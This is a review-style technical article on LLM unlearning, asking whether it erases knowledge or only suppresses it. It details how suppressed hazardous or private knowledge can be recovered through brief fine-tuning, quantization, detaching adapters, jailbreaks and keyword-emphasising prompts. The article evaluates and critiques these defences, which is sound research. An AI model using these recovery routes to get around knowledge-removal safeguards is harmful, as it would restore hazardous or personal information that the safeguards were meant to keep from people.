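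Tests of neighbouring facts should use facts that are actually related to the unlearned one. After unlearning France's capital, for example, they should cover Italy's capital, which shares the relation, and France's currency, which shares the subject. Tests of harmless contexts should reuse the suppressed terms and check that the answers are correct. Tests of general skills should include both factual exams and multi-step problems, and should compare the unlearned model with a control trained on the retain loss alone. In ADU, training on the retain loss seemed to account for most of the drop in MMLU score.

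Small test sets can also miss damage. With 100 questions and accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a 5-point loss could be reported as "no significant loss."

To test whether unlearning damages a model's ability to read from its prompt, researchers could hide a forgotten fact and an unrelated passphrase in texts of increasing length, then compare how well the unlearned and original models retrieve each. If the unlearned model finds the passphrase but not the fact, the damage is specific to the forgotten subject. If it finds neither, unlearning has harmed in-context retrieval in general.

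## Is the knowledge removed or only harder to reach?

A model that no longer recalls a fact from its weights may have lost the stored information or only its usual way of finding it. Some evidence points to the second explanation. Edited models return to an old answer after certain prefixes. Edits to the components that extract an answer are easier to reverse than edits to the lookup. Restoring the original contributions on ADU's selected paths brought back much of the lost accuracy. Other researchers have tested this more directly by restoring parts of an unlearned model or training it further.

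### Restoring one part of the model at a time

Each hidden unit in a feed-forward block adds a fixed vector to the block's output, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input. If the fixed vectors hold the facts, an unlearning method could hide a fact by changing only the coefficients, or by changing what attention brings to the block. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these possibilities in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*.

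They worked with Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B and chose ten well-known subjects for each, such as Harry Potter and the Olympic Games. For each subject, they took 6,000 passages from the model's pretraining text, or from a public replica in Llama's case, and trained the model to forget them. They used two methods, DPO and gradient ascent with a penalty for drift on other text. Then they copied one ingredient at a time from the original model into the unlearned one, in five consecutive layers, and measured the recovery:

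$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{E_{\text{restored}}}{E_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

$E$ is the mean squared difference between a model's logits and those of the original model, over 30 tokens of each answer. If restoring something cuts $E$ from 10 to 2, the recovery is 0.8.

In a second version of the experiment, they held the other two ingredients at their unlearned values, so that restoring attention in one layer couldn't also repair the coefficients in later layers. These are the highest recoveries:

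| Restored from the original model | Later layers free to respond | Other ingredients held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vectors | below 0.001 | very small |
| Attention outputs | above 0.4 | about 0.08 (Llama), 0.2 (OLMo) |
| Coefficients | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Attention outputs and coefficients | above 0.9 | not applicable |

The coefficients had most of their effect in the last three layers. Attention contributed too, but mainly by changing the input to the feed-forward blocks in those layers.

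Hong and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves the knowledge in place and changes how the model retrieves it. The coefficient result is the best support for this, because the restored coefficients were multiplying the unlearned model's own fixed vectors, so those vectors must still work. The near-zero result for the fixed vectors is less informative, since restoring a vector adds nothing if its coefficient stays near zero.

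The experiment doesn't show where the facts are stored, though. The restored coefficients come from a run in which the original model had already recalled the answer, so copying them into the last layers partly copies in the answer. Early layers could have lost information without this test detecting it.

Neither of the two methods targets attention. Attention Shifting and ADU do. Both train adapters only in the attention blocks, so any fact stored in the feed-forward weights is still there after unlearning.

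### Reversal by further training

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested how easily unlearned knowledge returns. In one experiment, they trained Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to forget a set of scientific abstracts and computer code, using six variants of gradient ascent, NPO and training on random labels. Accuracy on the forget set was 78.9% before unlearning and fell by up to 21 points, depending on the method and the learning rate. A single round of fine-tuning on the forget set brought accuracy back to about 77% for both gradient ascent with a drift penalty and training on random labels.

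Fine-tuning on the forget set can overstate how much knowledge survived, because it can reteach the material to a model that has lost it. A fairer test trains the model on something else and checks whether the forgotten facts come back. Guo and colleagues did this by retraining models on only half of the edited athletes. Xu and colleagues also tried related retain-set text and unrelated text, in amounts matched to the forget set. Both restored performance, but more slowly than the forget set did. It would help to know how fast a model that had never seen the forget set learns it, since relearning is evidence of surviving knowledge only if the unlearned model learns faster.

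They sort the outcomes by two questions: whether the model's other abilities collapsed, and whether fine-tuning could restore performance on the forget set.

| | Other abilities mostly intact | Other abilities collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning restores the knowledge | Usual after a single request | Gradient ascent and random labels, after repeated requests at moderate settings |
| Fine-tuning doesn't restore it | One apparent case | Some runs with repeated requests |

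The lower left cell is the goal of unlearning, and Xu and colleagues describe it as exceptionally hard to reach. Even their one case is only "seemingly" irreversible, since a longer or different round of training might restore the knowledge.

The upper right cell matters most for judging other tests. Models there looked ruined, and adversarial prompts, jailbreaks, quantization and five worked examples from the forget set all failed to bring the knowledge back, but brief fine-tuning restored it. So a model can withstand all of these attacks, which leave its weights unchanged or nearly unchanged, and still have the knowledge. Xu and colleagues suggest that small changes near the output can wreck a model's scores while its internal features stay intact, which fits the finding that the last few feed-forward blocks are mostly responsible for hiding a fact.

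### Reversal by quantization

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory. Four-bit quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of the 16 values allowed in its group. Suppose those values are 0.02 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.117 to 0.113. Both numbers round to 0.12, so the change disappears. Unlearning methods often make only small changes, to protect the model's other abilities, and rounding can erase them.

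Four-bit compression can weaken unlearning substantially without fully reversing it. It cut TULIP's Forget Quality, which is a p-value, from 0.89 to 0.30. At 0.30 the model still doesn't differ significantly from a retrained one, so most of the unlearning may have survived. A method that changes the weights more should lose less to rounding, but it would probably do more damage to other knowledge.

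People who do this need not be attackers. Many users compress open models simply to run them on their own computers.

### Which tests the attention methods have faced

Tan and colleagues checked whether Attention Shifting holds up when someone asks about a forgotten author in different words. They rephrased the questions, perturbed them and added noise, then counted how often the forgotten tokens were missing from the model's 50 most likely predictions:

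| Version of the question | Forgotten tokens outside the top 50 | ROUGE-L | Invented answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 0.02 | 0% |
| Rephrased | 92% | 0.11 | 7% |
| Perturbed | 94% | 0.07 | 5% |
| Noised | 93% | 0.09 | 7% |

The first column barely changes, so the suppression doesn't depend on the exact wording of a question. The other two columns get slightly worse. Overlap with the true answer rises, and the model starts to invent answers where it used to give none.

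Tan and colleagues infer that the method has suppressed the underlying memory pathways and not just masked them. Their numbers can't establish that because there is no score from a retrained model to compare them with, as was also true of the top-five test. If the model gives the true birthplace a much lower probability than other cities, that could even help someone work out what the model was meant to forget.

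In discussing its limits, the paper more cautiously describes the method as behavioural suppression. It says that traces of the knowledge may remain in the model's internal representations and that fine-tuning on the forgotten data can bring the knowledge back. It also warns that when a company handles one removal request after another, retain-set text that resembles previously forgotten material may partly undo the earlier unlearning, even without an attacker.

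ADU faced six attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all of them through prompts or sampling. *Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing* puts them in two groups and reports the highest WMDP accuracy that any attack in each group achieved:

- The first group changes the setting of the question, with worked examples, masked words, or role-play combined with step-by-step reasoning.
- The second group adapts to the model, by shifting the anchor tokens, probing over several turns, or sampling many answers.

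Under attack, ADU had lower accuracy than Attention Shifting and the prompt-based method ALU in both groups. In the first group, accuracy rose less for Attention Shifting than for ADU, but from a higher starting point. In the second group, it rose least for ADU. This is decent evidence that rewording and persistence don't easily defeat ADU.

The main experiments on ADU do not test whether the unlearning survives further fine-tuning or quantization, and Zare Zade and colleagues report no such tests for attention smoothing. This is a serious gap because both changes have reversed unlearning by other methods.

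Smoothing was tested on a long series of removal requests on TOFU, up to 90% of the authors in nine steps, and its average of utility and forgetting stayed close to 75. Each step trains the model further, which could bring back knowledge of authors removed earlier. Zare Zade and colleagues measured forgetting only on the authors from the current step, so knowledge of an author removed in the first step might have returned by the ninth without affecting the score.

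Tian and Zhou's test of ALMPU comes closest to a fine-tuning test of an attention method. Fine-tuning on 50 forget-set examples brought back much of the hazardous knowledge. ALMPU also includes RMU, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of changing attention, but it gives little reason to expect ADU or Attention Shifting to resist fine-tuning.

Another particularly suitable test for these methods would be a prompt that pushes attention back towards keywords. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* finds that emphasising the right keywords can bring back knowledge that a model seemed to have lost. Attention Shifting reduces attention to such words, so this kind of prompt would oppose it directly.

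### Detaching an adapter

If a company distributes an adapter $BA$ and the frozen matrix $W$ as separate files, anyone can undo the unlearning by loading $W$ alone, which restores the original model.

Merging means computing $W'=W+BA$ and distributing only $W'$. The user then has no separate file to leave out, and can't subtract $BA$ without knowing it. If the original model is public, though, a determined user can download it instead, so merging achieves nothing against them. This applies to the WMDP experiments, which remove knowledge from open models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Merging helps more when the facts came from private fine-tuning and nobody outside the company has the earlier weights.

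Even after merging, $W'$ is very close to $W$. The update responds to only a few directions in the input, and the matrices without adapters don't change at all. Merging means nobody can simply remove the suppression, but it doesn't delete anything the adapter had left in place.

Quantizing the base model leaves an adapter intact if the adapter is kept separate and at full precision. Once the adapter is merged, its small changes are rounded along with the rest of the weights, so quantization may erase them by accident, even though merging makes the adapter harder to detach.

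Attention Shifting places its adapters after the query and key projections. A linear adapter there can merge into the projection, but a non-linear one can't, so it would remain a separate part that someone could remove.

### Erasing an activation signature

Some methods try to unlearn more deeply by targeting the model's internal representation of a subject. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) does this in three stages for real people and other entities from Wikipedia.

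They first run many prompts about the subject through the model, including direct questions, requests for explanations and questions with false premises, and record the activations in the feed-forward blocks. The average of these activations, minus the average of artificial ones made with random noise, gives the subject's signature, a direction $d$ of length one. Next, they insert a small module that weakens this direction in the activation $h$:

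$$h'=h+\alpha\,(h\cdot d)\,d$$

With $\alpha=-1$, the component along $d$ disappears, so $h=(3,4)$ and $d=(1,0)$ give $h'=(0,4)$. The module switches on only when $h$ points unusually strongly along $d$. The final step is to train a low-rank adapter to refuse as the modified model does, with penalties on the old answer and on the subject's name, and then remove the modules.

The evaluation combines two measures to tell whether knowledge is erased or only concealed. Leakage is the share of prompts for which the model writes the subject's name. EL10 reflects how much probability the model gives the name early in its answer.

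| Classification | Leakage | EL10 | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| True erasure | at most 5% | below 1 | Mistral 3B and 7B, Llama 8B, Qwen 14B |
| Obfuscation | at most 5% | above 1 | Llama 3B, Qwen 8B, DeepSeek 8B |
| Instability | above 5% | any | Qwen 3B, DeepSeek 3B |

By this standard, the method succeeded in four of nine models. Mahmood and colleagues write that standard models such as Llama and Mistral reach true erasure at every size, but their result for Llama 3B, an EL10 of 3.06, contradicts that.

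The standard is too weak to justify the word "erasure". EL10 is a probability of output tokens, not a measure of what the model represents internally, and the training directly penalises the subject's name, so a model that had only learned to avoid the name would pass. The signature may also be less specific than it sounds, because it separates text about the subject from noise. Separating it from text about similar people would be a harder test.

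On TOFU, with 20 authors to forget, the method gave Llama-2-7B-chat a Forget Quality of 0.99 and a Model Utility of 0.62, the same utility as a retrained model. SimNPO, the best competitor, scored 0.45 and 0.62. But Forget Quality compares outputs too, and the experiments with planted facts showed that changing the wrong weights can produce equally good outputs.

Mahmood and colleagues did not test later fine-tuning or jailbreaks, and they ran each model only once. They say the method offers no mathematical guarantee that the knowledge is beyond recovery. The method also stores its changes in an adapter on a frozen model, so detaching the adapter would restore the knowledge.

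### When suppression is enough

If a company runs a model on its own servers and users can only send it prompts, they can't detach an adapter, compress the weights or train the model further. Suppression then only has to stop prompts from drawing the fact out, and the attention methods have at least some good results on that. It could be a reasonable choice here, perhaps with an output filter as a second barrier. The case for it is weaker if the company also sells fine-tuning as a service, or if someone steals the weights.

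Open weights remove that protection. Zare Zade and colleagues make the related point that methods that act only while a model is running leave the weights unchanged, and so don't suit an open release. A method that changes the weights but leaves the knowledge recoverable has much the same problem, though it does make recovery harder. For hazardous knowledge, that difficulty may be what matters. Suppression has achieved nearly everything that removal could if recovering the material takes as much data and effort as teaching it to a model that never had it, but it has achieved little if 50 examples are enough.

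A legal duty to erase is different because it can cover what a company keeps, not only what its users see. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. How that right applies to a model's weights is a legal question that benchmark scores can't settle. A company that keeps the original weights and puts an adapter on top would have an especially weak case for having erased the data, since it still holds a model that can recite it. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models. The term could also mislead customers, since someone told that a company has "unlearned" their records could easily think the records are gone.
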